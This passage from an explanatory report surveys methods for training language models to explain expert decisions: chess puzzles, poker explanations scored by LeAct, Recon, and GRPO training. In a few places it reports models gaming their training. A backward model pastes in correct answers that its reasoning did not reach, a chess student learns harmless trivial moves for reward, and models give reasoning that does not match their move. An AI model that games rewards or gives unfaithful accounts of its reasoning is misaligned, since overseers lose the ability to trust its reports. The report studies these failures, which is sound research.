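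These differences are small for a test of this size. With 900 puzzles, the difference between two scores near 20 percent has a standard error of about 1.8 points, even before counting variation between training runs. The drop without feigned discovery is about twice that, so it is probably real, but the other two drops could easily be due to chance. Accuracy depended far more on the amount of data, reaching 29.7 percent with 16,000 explanations and 40.9 percent with the full set. The comparisons don't include a student trained on the same puzzles and moves without explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations add to behaviour cloning.

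### Are C1's explanations faithful?

Tang and colleagues say that their method produces "faithful, grounded explanations" and captures the expert's "full reasoning process". Whether this is right depends on whether the explanations describe the decisions of Stockfish, Gemini-3-Flash or C1.

For Stockfish, the claim is only partly right. A text that correctly repeats the principal variation reports how the engine expected the game to continue, but it omits the moves the engine rejected. The group found that showing the teacher more of these alternatives lowered accuracy, so it left them out. This is a reasonable choice for training a puzzle solver, but it removes information about how Stockfish decided. The theme tags make the text less faithful to the engine's reasoning, because an explanation built around the word "fork" may reflect a label in the Lichess database that Stockfish never used.

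The prompt gave Gemini-3-Flash the moves, so its explanations aren't a record of how it found them either. They read like natural reasoning only because of the feigned-discovery prompt. On its own, the model failed on 59 percent of the test puzzles, so many of the training texts probably describe a discovery it could not have made.

Hiding the answer may even tie a text more closely to it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, gave a Qwen model questions with finished answers and asked for the reasoning in between. In one condition they told it not to reveal the answer until the end. They then measured how much the answer influenced each word by averaging this difference over the text:

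H(next token | question, text so far) − H(next token | question, answer, text so far).

H is entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. If the model is choosing among eight equally likely words without the answer but only two with it, the difference is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Telling the model to hide the answer reduced the number of words its text shared with the answer, but increased this measure of dependence. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model must track the answer to avoid mentioning it. They studied open-ended questions rather than chess, so the effect on C1's training texts may differ. But their result is a good reason not to treat a text that omits the answer as evidence that the teacher reasoned without it.

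C1's explanation could influence its own move even if nothing in it is true of Stockfish or Gemini. The group didn't test this. They measured only whether the first move was right, which they treated as a proxy for the quality of the reasoning. As the STaR examples showed, a model can reach a right answer with a poor reason. Reinforcement learning doesn't correct this, because a correct move earns the full reward whether or not the sentences before it are true. To test faithfulness, someone would have to change the explanation and see whether the move changes, which a later section covers.

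Reinforcement learning on the hardest puzzles added only 1.1 points, compared with 7.2 on the theme-balanced set, and Tang and colleagues suspect that the explanations of hard puzzles "may not faithfully capture the underlying logic". This is plausible, but the scores don't establish it, because hard puzzles also give the model fewer correct answers to learn from, which would produce the same pattern. The fall from 26 to 22 percent on expert puzzles is a difference of four puzzles, which could easily be chance.

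### Useful reasons need not be the expert's own

A reason can help a student even if the expert never had it. If a student learns from C1's training texts to check whether a rook guards the square its queen is about to enter, that check will help it find moves like queen takes f7, whether or not Stockfish represents anything similar. The robot experiment is more direct evidence. Both students had the same demonstrations, but the one that learned from o3's explanations reached 65 percent, compared with 58 percent for the other.

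What makes a rationale useful is clearer from a formula that Zelikman and colleagues give for a model that writes a rationale before its answer. In this report's notation, it is

p(a | s) = Σ p(r | s) p(a | s, r),

where the sum runs over every rationale r the student might write. A rationale contributes a lot only if the student is likely to write it from the state alone and it then leads to the right action. Suppose one kind of text leads to the right move 95 percent of the time, but the student thinks of it in only 1 percent of cases. It adds less than 0.01 to the probability of the right move. A text that works 60 percent of the time and comes to the student in half of cases adds 0.3. The formula makes no reference to how the expert decided.

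A teacher that sees the action can easily write explanations that make sense only to someone who already knows the answer. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues measured the damage this can do. They had Qwen3-8B write solutions to 935 maths problems, once given only the problem and once also given the correct answer and asked to reach it. They kept only solutions that ended correctly and fine-tuned a copy of the same model on each set. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the copy trained on unaided solutions scored 95.1 percent and the other copy scored 78.9 percent. On harder olympiad-style problems from the AIME competition, the scores were 71.7 and 44.4 percent.

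The solutions written with the answer in view tended to state it early and then justify it, and the student learned to do the same. On new problems, it gave an answer early more often than the copy trained on unaided solutions, and it more often ran out of space before finishing. Shortening the unaided solutions to the same length did not reproduce the harm, so length was not the cause.

Most of the loss came from asking the model to justify the answer. When Lee and colleagues left the answer visible but told the model to derive the result before stating it, the loss fell from 16.2 points to 4.3. With neutral instructions, it was about one point. They found no loss on multiple-choice tests, which suggests that the problem is confined to tasks where the student has to work out an answer.

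This is a serious objection to the simplest form of the recipe, but it doesn't show that C1 would have done better without it. Qwen3-8B could already solve most of the maths problems, so unaided solutions were available, and the student's score was high enough to fall a long way. C1's student began near zero, and its teacher could not solve many of the puzzles alone. The feigned-discovery prompt, like the milder instructions, also asks for analysis that works towards the move, which may be why removing it lowered C1's accuracy. However, Peng and colleagues found that telling a model to hide the answer made the resulting texts worse for training. Their results improved by up to ten points when the teacher first wrote an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", and then filled it in.

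If the teacher model can sometimes find the expert's action unaided, it is probably better to hide the action and keep only the attempts that reach it, as UI-TARS does. If the teacher never finds the action, it has to see the action to explain it. In that case, the maths results suggest asking it to reason from the state to the action rather than to defend the action.

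## How can candidate explanations be scored by how well they predict the action?

A teacher that sees the expert's action can write many explanations of it, so training requires a way to choose which ones the student should learn from. One method is to hide the action, give the student the state and a single explanation, and measure how likely the student is to choose the expert's action. Yang and colleagues built LeAct around this test, keeping explanations that raise the probability of the expert's action and discarding the rest.

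### A sum over every possible explanation

LeAct treats the explanation as a *latent variable*, which is something a model assumes to lie between the quantities it can observe. The log contains the state s and the action a, and the rationale r comes between them. The student's probability of choosing the expert's action is then the sum from the previous section:

p(a | s) = Σ p(r | s) p(a | s, r).

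Training should raise log p(a | s) over all the demonstrations, as in behaviour cloning, but with a student that reasons first. That makes p(a | s) a sum over all possible rationales, which has too many terms to compute directly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible rationales of 100 tokens. We could estimate the sum by having the student write some rationales from the state alone and averaging p(a | s, r) over them. But if only one rationale in a thousand leads to the expert's action, a small sample will usually not include one.

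Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, worked out how to train on such a sum when the rationale settles the answer, for example by ending "The answer is (a)." The direction in which to adjust the model's parameters is

∇ log p(a | s) = Σ p(r | s, a) ∇ log p(r | s).

The probability that the student wrote r, given that it went on to choose a, is p(r | s, a). By Bayes' rule, this equals p(r | s) p(a | s, r) / p(a | s). The ideal training texts are therefore the ones the student would write when it reaches the expert's action.

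Phan and colleagues' method, TRICE, stores one rationale for each question. At each step, the model writes a new rationale without seeing the answer. If the new rationale reaches the correct answer, it replaces the stored one. On the GSM8K maths problems, a Google PaLM 2 model tuned with TRICE scored 74.7 percent, compared with 53.5 percent for STaR. A simpler procedure, which drew several rationales per question and learned from those that reached the correct answer, scored 77.9 percent.

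All of these procedures need the model to sometimes find the answer by itself. If it never does, it has to learn from explanations written with knowledge of the answer, and the training has to correct for that knowledge.

### Correcting for having seen the action

Let q(r | s, a) be the probability that a model shown both the state and the action writes r. Yang and colleagues call this model the *backward proposal*. To correct for the fact that it saw the action, each rationale gets an *importance weight*:

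w = p(r | s) p(a | s, r) / q(r | s, a).

If we draw rationales from q and average their weights, q cancels, and the average approaches p(a | s). With a limited number of draws, the logarithm of the average weight underestimates log p(a | s) on average, but the gap shrinks as the number grows. We can therefore improve the student by raising this estimate, which we do by fine-tuning on every sampled rationale followed by the action, weighting each rationale by its share of the total weight.

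Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, used these weights before LeAct did, to train a model on web pages about mathematics. They regard a page as the result of thinking that the writer left out. A model with 1.1 billion parameters first learned the format from thoughts that GPT-4o-mini wrote for an initial batch of pages. It then wrote four candidate thoughts for each passage. The researchers drew one at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and added it to the training text. They then trained a new model on the result and repeated the process. Scores on the competition problems in MATH rose over three rounds, and also rose as the number of candidates went from one to eight.

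LeAct adapts this approach to actions. Yang and colleagues split the weight into three factors:

w = p(a | s) × exp Δ × ρ,

where Δ = log p(a | s, r) − log p(a | s) and ρ = p(r | s) / q(r | s, a).

The factor p(a | s) is the same for every explanation of a given action, so it cancels when we compare those explanations. The factor exp Δ is how many times more likely the expert's action becomes once the student has read the explanation. The ratio ρ compares how likely the student is to write the explanation from the state alone with how likely the backward model is to write it after seeing the action.

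### Four explanations of a call

Suppose the expert calls in a hand of poker, and the student would call with probability 0.25. The backward model writes four explanations. The first connects the cards and the betting to calling, and after reading it the student calls with probability 0.60. The second is vague and raises the probability only to 0.30. The third is misleading and lowers it to 0.15. The fourth is just the sentence "The right action is to call", which raises it to 0.99. For the first explanation, Δ = ln(0.60 / 0.25) = 0.88.

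| Explanation | Probability of calling | exp Δ | Δ | ρ (assumed) | exp Δ × ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connects cards and betting to the call | 0.60 | 2.40 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Vague | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Misleading | 0.15 | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Only states the action | 0.99 | 3.96 | 1.38 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

LeAct ranks explanations by Δ and keeps the top K that have a positive score, usually with K = 2. If the pool held only the first three explanations, LeAct would keep the useful and vague ones and drop the misleading one. When we add the bare statement, it ranks first even though it gives no reason for calling, and LeAct also drops the vague explanation.

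Including ρ would prevent this. Suppose the backward model writes the bare statement 20 percent of the time, while the student, which normally discusses its cards first, writes it 0.2 percent of the time. Then ρ is 0.01, and the bare statement has the lowest weight of the four. The table's assumed ratios for the other three are closer to 1 because a student might well write something similar without knowing the action. The penalty for the bare statement would be smaller if the student often announced a guess without reasons, because ρ would then be higher.

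Yang and colleagues leave ρ out of the score because they find its two terms difficult to compute. They argue that ρ is roughly constant across explanations of the same action, in which case omitting it doesn't change the ranking. The bare statement is an example of how this assumption can fail, and the checks they cite in support of it don't measure ρ.

Keeping ρ can cause problems too. When Phan and colleagues tried training with the full weights, the rationales sometimes shrank until they were empty. The student usually gives each token a slightly lower probability than the backward model does, and these ratios multiply over the length of the text. If each token is 2 percent less likely, ρ is 0.67 for a rationale of 20 tokens but 0.018 for one of 200, so the short one gets 38 times as much weight. Careful tuning sometimes prevented the shrinkage, but then the backward model learned to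 write as if it had not seen the answer and to paste the correct answer in at the end, even when its reasoning had led to a different one.

### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

LeAct hides part of the expert's answer from the backward model instead of using ρ. One of the paper's examples uses Leduc Hold'em, a small poker game with one private card per player and one shared public card. The prompt replaces the solver's exact probabilities with the description "Fold often; call sometimes; raise never", and the model has to explain this strategy without quoting probabilities. Since the score depends on the exact numbers, repeating the description can't earn a perfect score.

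An explanation that restates the action can still get a good score. In the example of an explanation that passes, the model writes that its seven doesn't match the public three and that the opponent's bet suggests a strong hand, then concludes that the action should "lean toward folding, mix in calls, and rarely raise." This ending is almost the same as the description in the prompt, so we can't tell whether the reasons or the restatement raised the score. Scoring the text again without its last sentence would help to separate the two. Yang and colleagues say that a purely circular text scores around zero or below, but they present their pair of examples as an illustration and don't count how often this happens.

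The LeAct paper checks whether the score rewards copied numbers by searching hundreds of thousands of candidate explanations, from two versions of Leduc, for any of the solver's probabilities written to three decimal places. Most candidates contained none, and among those with positive scores, the ones without copied numbers had a higher average score. This is good evidence that LeAct does more than reward exact quotation, but the search would miss a phrase like "about 40 percent" or "mostly fold".

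Leaving the solver's probabilities out of the prompt doesn't guarantee that they stay out of the explanations. In a variant of LeAct that trained the student on its own policy instead of the solver's, 93.6 percent of the backward explanations repeated them word for word. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the student had already nearly learned the solver's policy.

### From scores to training

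In each round of LeAct, the student serves as its own backward model and writes eight explanations per state. Scoring them requires a baseline for log p(a | s), which the student estimates from four rationales it writes without any hint.

The student writes its policy as text, such as "Fold: 0.65, Call: 0.35", and the scoring program reads the probabilities from that text rather than directly from the network. The program then measures how far the student's policy is from the solver's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Suppose the solver folds 70 percent of the time and calls 30 percent. If the student's baseline policy is 50–50, its divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.082. An explanation that moves the student to 65–35 reduces the divergence to about 0.006, so the explanation's Δ is about 0.077.

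A written policy could differ from the model's internal probabilities, so Yang and colleagues compared the two in a sample of Leduc states. In 89 to 98 percent of the states where at least one explanation had a positive score, the explanation that the internal probabilities ranked highest also had a positive score. The two measures therefore mostly agree on which explanations are worth keeping, but this doesn't show that they rank the same one highest.

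The student then trains on the surviving explanations in two ways. With π* as the expert's policy, the two losses are

forward: −[log p(r | s) + Σ π*(a | s) log p(a | s, r)], where the sum runs over the actions;

backward: −log p(r | s, description of π*).

The forward loss trains the student to write the explanation and then the expert's probabilities, given only the state. The backward loss trains it to write good explanations given the description, which should improve the candidates in the next round. But when Yang and colleagues compared versions on a Leduc game with 47,040 situations, training on the forward loss alone worked better than training on both. They suggest that the backward task adds noise.

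### How well the students play

The experiments mainly compare LeAct with *expert iteration*, in which the student writes eight rationales, each with a policy, from the state alone, keeps the two whose policies are closest to the expert's, trains on them, and repeats. The student is always Qwen3-8B, and expert iteration and LeAct start from the same fine-tuned version of it. Behaviour cloning skips the rationales. The table gives results for a single answer per state, except possibly in the last row.

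| Test | Measure | Cloning | Expert iteration | LeAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, 4,032 situations | Exploitability | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| Leduc, 47,040 | Exploitability | 0.024 | 0.319 | 0.037 |
| Leduc, 79,872 | Exploitability | 0.498 | 0.501 | 0.092 |
| Liar's Dice, 24,576 | Exploitability | 0.018 | 0.156 | 0.002 |
| Flop Hold'em, unseen situations | KL from solver | 0.0145 | 0.0053 | 0.0019 |
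| Leduc, unseen card ranks | Error (lower is better) | 2.110 | 2.071 | 0.716 |
| Cube stacking, unsolved tasks | Progress (higher is better) | 0.398 | 0.436 | 0.578 |

In the two smaller Leduc games, cloning beats LeAct, probably because the student can memorise the solver's policy. In the largest, LeAct is about a fifth as exploitable as either alternative. Yang and colleagues trained each method only once per game and report the best of up to three rounds, selected on the same measure they use to compare the methods. These limitations don't easily explain the wide gaps in the larger games, but the small gaps may not reflect real differences between the methods.

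The last three rows show results on states the students had not trained on. In Flop Hold'em, the students trained on about 80,000 situations and were then tested on 20,000 others. The group also had the students play each other for 50,000 hands per pairing. LeAct won by 60 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the game's two forced bets) per hand against the cloned student and by 62 against expert iteration. The paper gives margins of error of 13 and 28, which are labeled standard errors in one place and 95 percent intervals in another, but both wins are probably real either way.

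In the same matches, the cloned student beat the one trained by expert iteration by 41, even though its policy was further from the solver's in the table. That result has a margin of 31 and could be chance. Still, a policy that is closer to the solver's on average won't necessarily win more chips, because a few errors in large pots can lose more than many small errors.

The test with unseen card ranks is harder. The students learned from hands containing only twos, fours, sixes, eights and tens, and then had to play threes, fives, sevens, nines and jacks. A person who can play a four and a six has a good idea of how to play a five. LeAct's error was about a third of the other methods', which suggests that its student learned something about how ranks compare. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the student still played badly and describe the gain as a less catastrophic failure.

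The cube-stacking tasks come from BuilderBench, a set of problems for a simulated robot arm. The demonstrations were successful runs by three language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On 20 tasks that none of these models had solved, the LeAct student made more progress than the other students and slightly more than the best runs of the three models (0.492). This lead may come from taking the best of many attempts. On the 26 tasks with successful demonstrations, LeAct averaged only 0.353 on a single attempt, below expert iteration (0.502) and the model it started from (0.545). It led only when scored on its best of 64 attempts at each task. LeAct therefore suits settings where someone can check many attempts and keep the best, but not a robot that must succeed on its first attempt.

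### Where the advantage comes from

To test the scoring step, Yang and colleagues trained two students on explanations from the same pool, for the Leduc game with 47,040 situations. For each situation, one student was given the explanation with the highest Δ and the other was given one chosen at random. The first student was less exploitable. Because everything else was the same, this is the most direct evidence that the choice of explanations matters.

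LeAct's lead over expert iteration may not come from Δ itself. The baseline is the same for every explanation of a state, so ranking by Δ gives the same order as ranking by closeness to the solver, which expert iteration already does. The baseline only sets the cutoff below which LeAct discards an explanation. LeAct also differs from expert iteration by using a description of the expert's policy to write its explanations, training on the expert's exact policy, and adding the backward loss.

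Yang and colleagues isolated the second of these by running each method with each training target. The starting model had an exploitability of 1.670.

| Exploitability after two rounds | Trained on the solver's policy | Trained on the student's own policy |
|---|---|---|
| LeAct | 0.157 | 1.057 |
| Expert iteration | 1.028 | 0.443 |

They conclude that the gap comes from LeAct's scoring and not from the training target. The numbers support a weaker claim, that LeAct's advantage depends on combining its explanations with the solver's exact probabilities. LeAct is far better than expert iteration when both train on the solver's policy, but worse when both train on the student's own policy. The paper also states that only LeAct with the solver's policy and expert iteration with the student's own improved on the starting model, but in this table all four combinations did.

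Of 46 BuilderBench tasks, LeAct solved 21 at least once in 64 attempts when it trained on the expert's action, and 14 when it trained on its own. Expert iteration solved 10 with the expert's action and 2 with its own. The starting model had solved 15, so only LeAct trained on the expert's action improved on it.

LeAct also seems to have used more computing time. The paper says the two methods take essentially the same computing time to train, but for the 47,040-situation game it estimates about 36 GPU-hours per round for LeAct and 10 for expert iteration. More rounds of expert iteration might have narrowed the gap.

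### What a high score is evidence of

Outside poker, the expert may supply only one action per state. In BuilderBench, Δ is therefore the student's score with the explanation minus its score without it, using the hand-made match score described earlier. An explanation that raises the student's score from 0.1 to 1 has a Δ of 0.9. Someone has to design such a score for each new field. For drug doses, that would mean deciding how much worse it is to choose the wrong drug than to get the dose wrong by 10 milligrams.

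LeAct also relies on explanations from stronger language models, although Yang and colleagues present it as a way to do without them. Qwen3-8B could not write usable poker explanations at first, so the group fine-tuned it on examples from larger models. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 wrote the examples for the smaller games, and three Claude models wrote 1,510 for Flop Hold'em. Qwen3-8B wrote the later explanations itself, but it had learned what a poker explanation looks like from models trained on human writing about poker.

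None of the results measure whether an explanation describes how the solver chose its action. A CFR solver adds up regrets, and no step in that computation assesses whether an opponent's bet is "evidence of a stronger range." The phrase may still be a correct reason to fold, and it may help the student fold at the right times.

Δ is better evidence about the student. A positive score means that the student's stated policy moved closer to the expert's when the student was given the explanation. However, Yang and colleagues measured Δ on candidate explanations before each round of fine-tuning, and training may change how much the student relies on what it writes.

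A high score in one state also can't distinguish between reasons that predict the same action there. For a patient with both symptoms in the earlier hospital log, the fever rationale and the white-cell rationale could get the same Δ, and LeAct could keep both.

### Reconstructing what a person said

The same idea can be applied to people's words, though the exact probability of a reply is rarely useful. In *Recon*, Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) try to predict a particular person's next remark (the action) from the conversation so far (the state). Their subjects are two US Supreme Court justices, two British prime ministers, two podcast hosts and two Reddit users.

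A language model sees a remark from a conversation and writes four trains of thought that could have led to it. For each one, a model that hasn't seen the remark tries to reconstruct the remark from the conversation and the train of thought. A third model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, scores each reconstruction against the real remark from 0 to 1 for style, intent and values. The method keeps the train of thought that produced the best reconstruction.

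Zhu and colleagues illustrate the aim with a person who orders orange juice in a café. "I was feeling thirsty" would explain ordering water just as well, whereas "I like orange juice" points to this drink. The second reason scores better but comes close to naming the action, so this method needs a defence against copying as much as LeAct does. The instructions forbid the writer to quote or allude to the remark being explained. In a version that trains the writer by reinforcement learning, a text that repeats the remark loses 2 points, which always puts it below one that doesn't, because the reconstruction score can't exceed 1.

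To test the selected texts, the group added them to examples of the person's past remarks and had a model predict new ones. A judge then compared these predictions with predictions based on a single unselected explanation. The selected texts probably gave a real but small advantage. With Qwen3-8B, they won 54.7 percent of comparisons, excluding ties, but the judge was the same Gemini model that had helped select the texts, which could have favoured them. With GPT-5.6 Terra as judge, they won 52.1 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 50.4 to 53.9, and the advantage was clear only for the Supreme Court. Two human raters judged 100 pairs of predictions from GPT-5-mini and preferred those based on the selected texts 60.7 percent of the time.

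The group trained the writer on the reconstruction score in only one setting, Prime Minister's Questions, and the results were mixed. The win rate was 70.0 percent when Qwen3-4B wrote the explanations and 50.0 percent when Qwen3-8B did. When the group instead trained Qwen3-8B to produce both the reasoning and the remark, and rewarded only the remark, its reasoning won 38.4 percent of comparisons across the four settings.

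Zhu and colleagues state that a successful reconstruction doesn't establish that the text recovers the person's real reasoning. In one experiment, they had GPT-5-mini play the person, so the real reasoning was available, at least as text. Predictions based on the reasoning GPT-5-mini wrote before its remarks beat predictions based on reasoning Qwen3-8B made up afterwards in 56.4 percent of 307 comparisons. This suggests that authentic reasons help prediction, but inauthentic ones might help too. For example, a well-chosen stereotype of a politician might predict his next answer.

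### One account for the whole record

LeAct and Recon score each explanation on one decision, so they can keep explanations that contradict each other. A student could learn that one patient got antibiotics because of a fever and that the next got them despite having one. Paul Christiano proposed *imitative generalisation* in 2020, and Beth Barnes described it in more detail in 2021. It avoids this problem by looking for a single text that accounts for all the data. Both are AI safety researchers who wanted predictions about new cases to rest on assumptions people can read and judge.

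If z is the text, the method looks for the z that maximises

log P(z) + Σ log P(aᵢ | sᵢ, z),

where the sum runs over every demonstration. P(z) is how plausible people find the account before they see the data, and P(aᵢ | sᵢ, z) is the probability they would give the recorded action if they believed it. Since people can't answer these questions for millions of cases, models would learn to imitate their answers. To predict a new case, the model estimates what a person who accepted the best z would expect.

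In the hospital log, a z that attributed every treatment to coughing would score badly, because the clinician treated only one of the two kinds of patient who had a cough. The fever account and the white-cell account both predict all the logged orders, so they tie on the sum and their ranking depends on P(z). A z that listed the logged orders would also tie, but people would presumably find it a poor account of how a clinician thinks, and it wouldn't help them with a patient who has a fever and a normal white-cell count.

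The term P(z) discourages text that only gives the answer away, much as ρ does in the importance weight. But ρ depends on what the student tends to write, while P(z) depends on what people find believable. The account that best describes a chess engine's policy may be one that people would rate very unlikely, or one too long for anyone to read.

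## Can reinforcement learning on matching the expert produce explanations?

A student can also learn from an expert without anyone supplying or scoring explanations, through the kind of reinforcement learning that C1 went through after fine-tuning. The student writes a chain of thought and then an action, and gets a reward if the action matches the expert's or if the expert rates it highly. The student finds any resulting explanations by trial and error.

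If the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the student's average reward in state s is p(a | s), the probability that it reaches the expert's action a. This is the same sum over rationales as before, but behaviour cloning and LeAct raise its logarithm, whereas reinforcement learning raises the probability itself. The two directions of adjustment are related by

∇p(a | s) = p(a | s) ∇log p(a | s).

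A state where the student chooses the expert's action one time in 1,000 therefore has a thousandth of the influence it would have if training used the logarithm.

### One update

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common algorithm for this training, compares several answers to the same question. Suppose the student answers the opening chess problem four times, and the reward is an engine's estimate of White's chance of winning after the move. The numbers here are invented.

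| Reason given | Move | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rook guards f7, so the king can't take, and mate follows on g7 | Queen takes f7 | 1.00 | +0.20 |
| The king is pinned, so it can't take the queen | Queen takes f7 | 1.00 | +0.20 |
| The rook wins a pawn and attacks the king | Rook takes f7 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| The capture removes an attacker of the knight | Pawn takes d4 | 0.50 | −0.30 |

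The average reward is 0.80. The last column, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of each answer. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the explanation or the move. The original version of GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.21 here.

With an all-or-nothing reward like C1's, the student learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. A graded reward still lets the student learn that one wrong move is better than another.

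The second explanation in the table is false, since a king can't be pinned, but it gets the same reward as the first. False reasons may get less reward over many positions if they lead to bad moves elsewhere, but this only happens if the student's move depends on what it has written. If the student picks the move from the board regardless of the text, every text has the same average reward, and training doesn't favour true explanations.

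### Students that know too little chess

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, tried this kind of training on three models with three to eight billion parameters (Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B). They used 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles and gave the student each position with a list of legal moves. A *sparse* reward was 1 for the puzzle's solution and 0 for any other move. A *dense* reward was the chance of winning after the move, as predicted by a separate chess network trained on Stockfish's evaluations.

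The sparse reward failed completely for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B. One of the Llama model's printed answers is a long string of unrelated words. The dense reward generally worked better, and also beat fine-tuning on the best moves without reasoning. But every model levelled off at solving 25 to 30 percent of the test puzzles, while the paper gives 60 to 80 percent for human experts. A puzzle counted as solved only if the student found the whole sequence of moves.

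To see whether the students simply lacked examples of good reasoning, the group fine-tuned the two larger models on about 1,000 explanations from o3 before the reinforcement learning. The models' texts became much more thorough, but Qwen2.5-7B levelled off at about the same accuracy and Llama3.1-8B did worse than before.

Hwang and colleagues concluded that the models had too little chess knowledge for reinforcement learning to build on. All the untrained models scored 0.0 percent when asked for the position after one to five given moves. When choosing between two moves from the MATE dataset, the best scored 53.7 percent, which is close to chance. This conclusion is plausible and fits C1's gain from reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on explanations. But the position test is strict, since a single misplaced piece makes an answer wrong, and the students went through the training set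 only once. The results therefore don't establish that longer training would fail.

One of the printed answers also shows how little the reward constrains the text. After training on the dense reward, Qwen2.5-3B chose a move that gives mate, White's queen to g7. Its explanation places Black's king in the centre instead of the corner and describes the mating move as bringing "safe material gain for the black king". The prompt's list of legal moves gave the move as Qg7#, where # means checkmate, so the model could have picked it without understanding the position.

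### Training on one move or on a line

If the students lack chess knowledge, fine-tuning can supply some before reinforcement learning begins. *ChessArena* (2025) first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on conversations about chess and records of games. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) compared several kinds of fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to see how each affected the model's later reasoning.

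Some datasets contained reasoning in words, such as answers from a larger model that had chosen good moves, explanations by models that had seen how play would continue, and Stockfish searches that a program had turned into sentences. Others had almost no prose. *Best Move* gave a position and the engine's move, as in behaviour cloning. *Best Line* gave the next four to six moves, counting both sides, and the resulting change in the engine's score.

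In trials with equal amounts of data, Best Move and Best Line were the most effective. The searches written out as sentences did poorly, although they were the most explicit account of how an engine decides. The researchers suggest that the stock phrases in these searches left the student model little to learn. After training on them, a small test model could predict 71 percent of the tokens with near certainty, compared with 24 percent for Best Line.

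The group then trained larger versions on Best Move, Best Line or both, each mixed with some of the other data. During reinforcement learning, the student had to play a move, pick the best or worst of five moves, and list a piece's legal moves. The table gives results before and after reinforcement learning.

| Measure | Best Move mix | Best Line mix | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen moves that were legal | 55 to 98% | 52 to 93% | 54 to 98% |
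| Average rank of legal moves (1 is best, 0 is worst) | 0.62 to 0.82 | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.58 to 0.83 |
| Correct picks from five, average of two tasks | 31 to 59% | 31 to 60% | 31 to 63% |
| Trivial moves | 3 to 12% | 3 to 25% | 2 to 22% |
| Moves mentioned in the reasoning that were legal | 48 to 83% | 48 to 88% | 47 to 90% |
| Quality of reasoning, out of 10 | 5.0 to 2.2 | 4.9 to 5.1 | 5.1 to 4.8 |

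Play improved a lot in all three versions. Trivial moves are those that do very little, such as pushing an edge pawn or shuffling a rook. In an early run that rewarded only the task of playing a move, the share of trivial moves rose from 4 to 55 percent while the average rank of the student's moves fell. The student had probably learned that a harmless legal move earns some reward and an illegal one earns none. Training on several tasks reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

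To measure hallucination, Dionisopoulos and colleagues had a language model list the moves and pieces mentioned in each text and a chess engine check them against the board. The reasoning became more accurate, although the reward never depended on its accuracy. This may be because a student that misreads the board is more likely to choose a bad move. However, the measure doesn't assess whether a legal move was relevant, and a vague text that mentions few moves can score well.

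Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, scored faithfulness, meaning how well the final move followed from the reasoning. The last row of the table averages this score with scores for how effective and how efficient the reasoning was. Although training made the Best Move version's text more accurate about the board, quality fell sharply, and the paper reports that the reasoning became unfaithful. In one example, the student considers moving its king or rooks, then plays a pawn move it hasn't mentioned.

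The paper suggests that a student trained on whole lines learns how positions develop and can put that into words, whereas one trained on single moves gains skill that it can't express. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiments don't test it directly. The advantage of Best Line is also less clear in the smaller trials, where average quality fell from 4.2 to 2.4 with Best Line alone and from 4.6 to 2.1 with Best Move alone.

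The judge's scores are only a rough guide. They correlated at 0.68 and 0.43 with the faithfulness scores of two of the researchers. They also measure only whether the text and the move agree. A move that contradicts the reasoning is good evidence that something else determined the move. But a student could choose a move first and then write a text that leads to it, and the judge would rate that text as faithful.

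### Explaining people's gambles

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, applied this training to human choices. Their dataset, choices13k, records how many people preferred each of two options. In one problem, option A pays $27 for certain, and option B pays $25 with a probability of 90 percent and $92 with a probability of 10 percent. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, explains its reasoning and then predicts the share of people who choose each option. Its reward is

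1 − |predicted share choosing B − actual share choosing B|,

plus a small bonus for the correct format. If 71 percent of people choose B and the student predicts 60 percent, the main reward is 0.89.

The group trained on 13,102 problems and tested on 1,462 others. Reinforcement learning reduced the mean squared error from 0.0694 to 0.0148, or from a typical error of about 26 percentage points to about 12. Fine-tuning the model to predict the shares directly, with no reasoning, gave an error of 0.0144. The difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance, so the explanations didn't improve the predictions. Reinforcement learning also took 80 hours on four processors, compared with about five hours on one for direct prediction.

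An earlier attempt used the original GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The student ended up writing the same calculation for every problem and predicting 50 percent. The researchers fixed this by removing the division, which had given too much weight to problems where the rewards were very similar.

They then tested whether the reasoning affected the predictions by swapping it between the trained and untrained models. The untrained model's error fell from 0.0694 to 0.0212 when it used the trained model's reasoning, and the trained model's error rose from 0.0148 to 0.0695 when it used the untrained model's. This is strong evidence that the student's prediction depends on its text. But they removed only the final figures before the swap, so a remark such as "most people will prefer B" could have remained and caused much of the effect.

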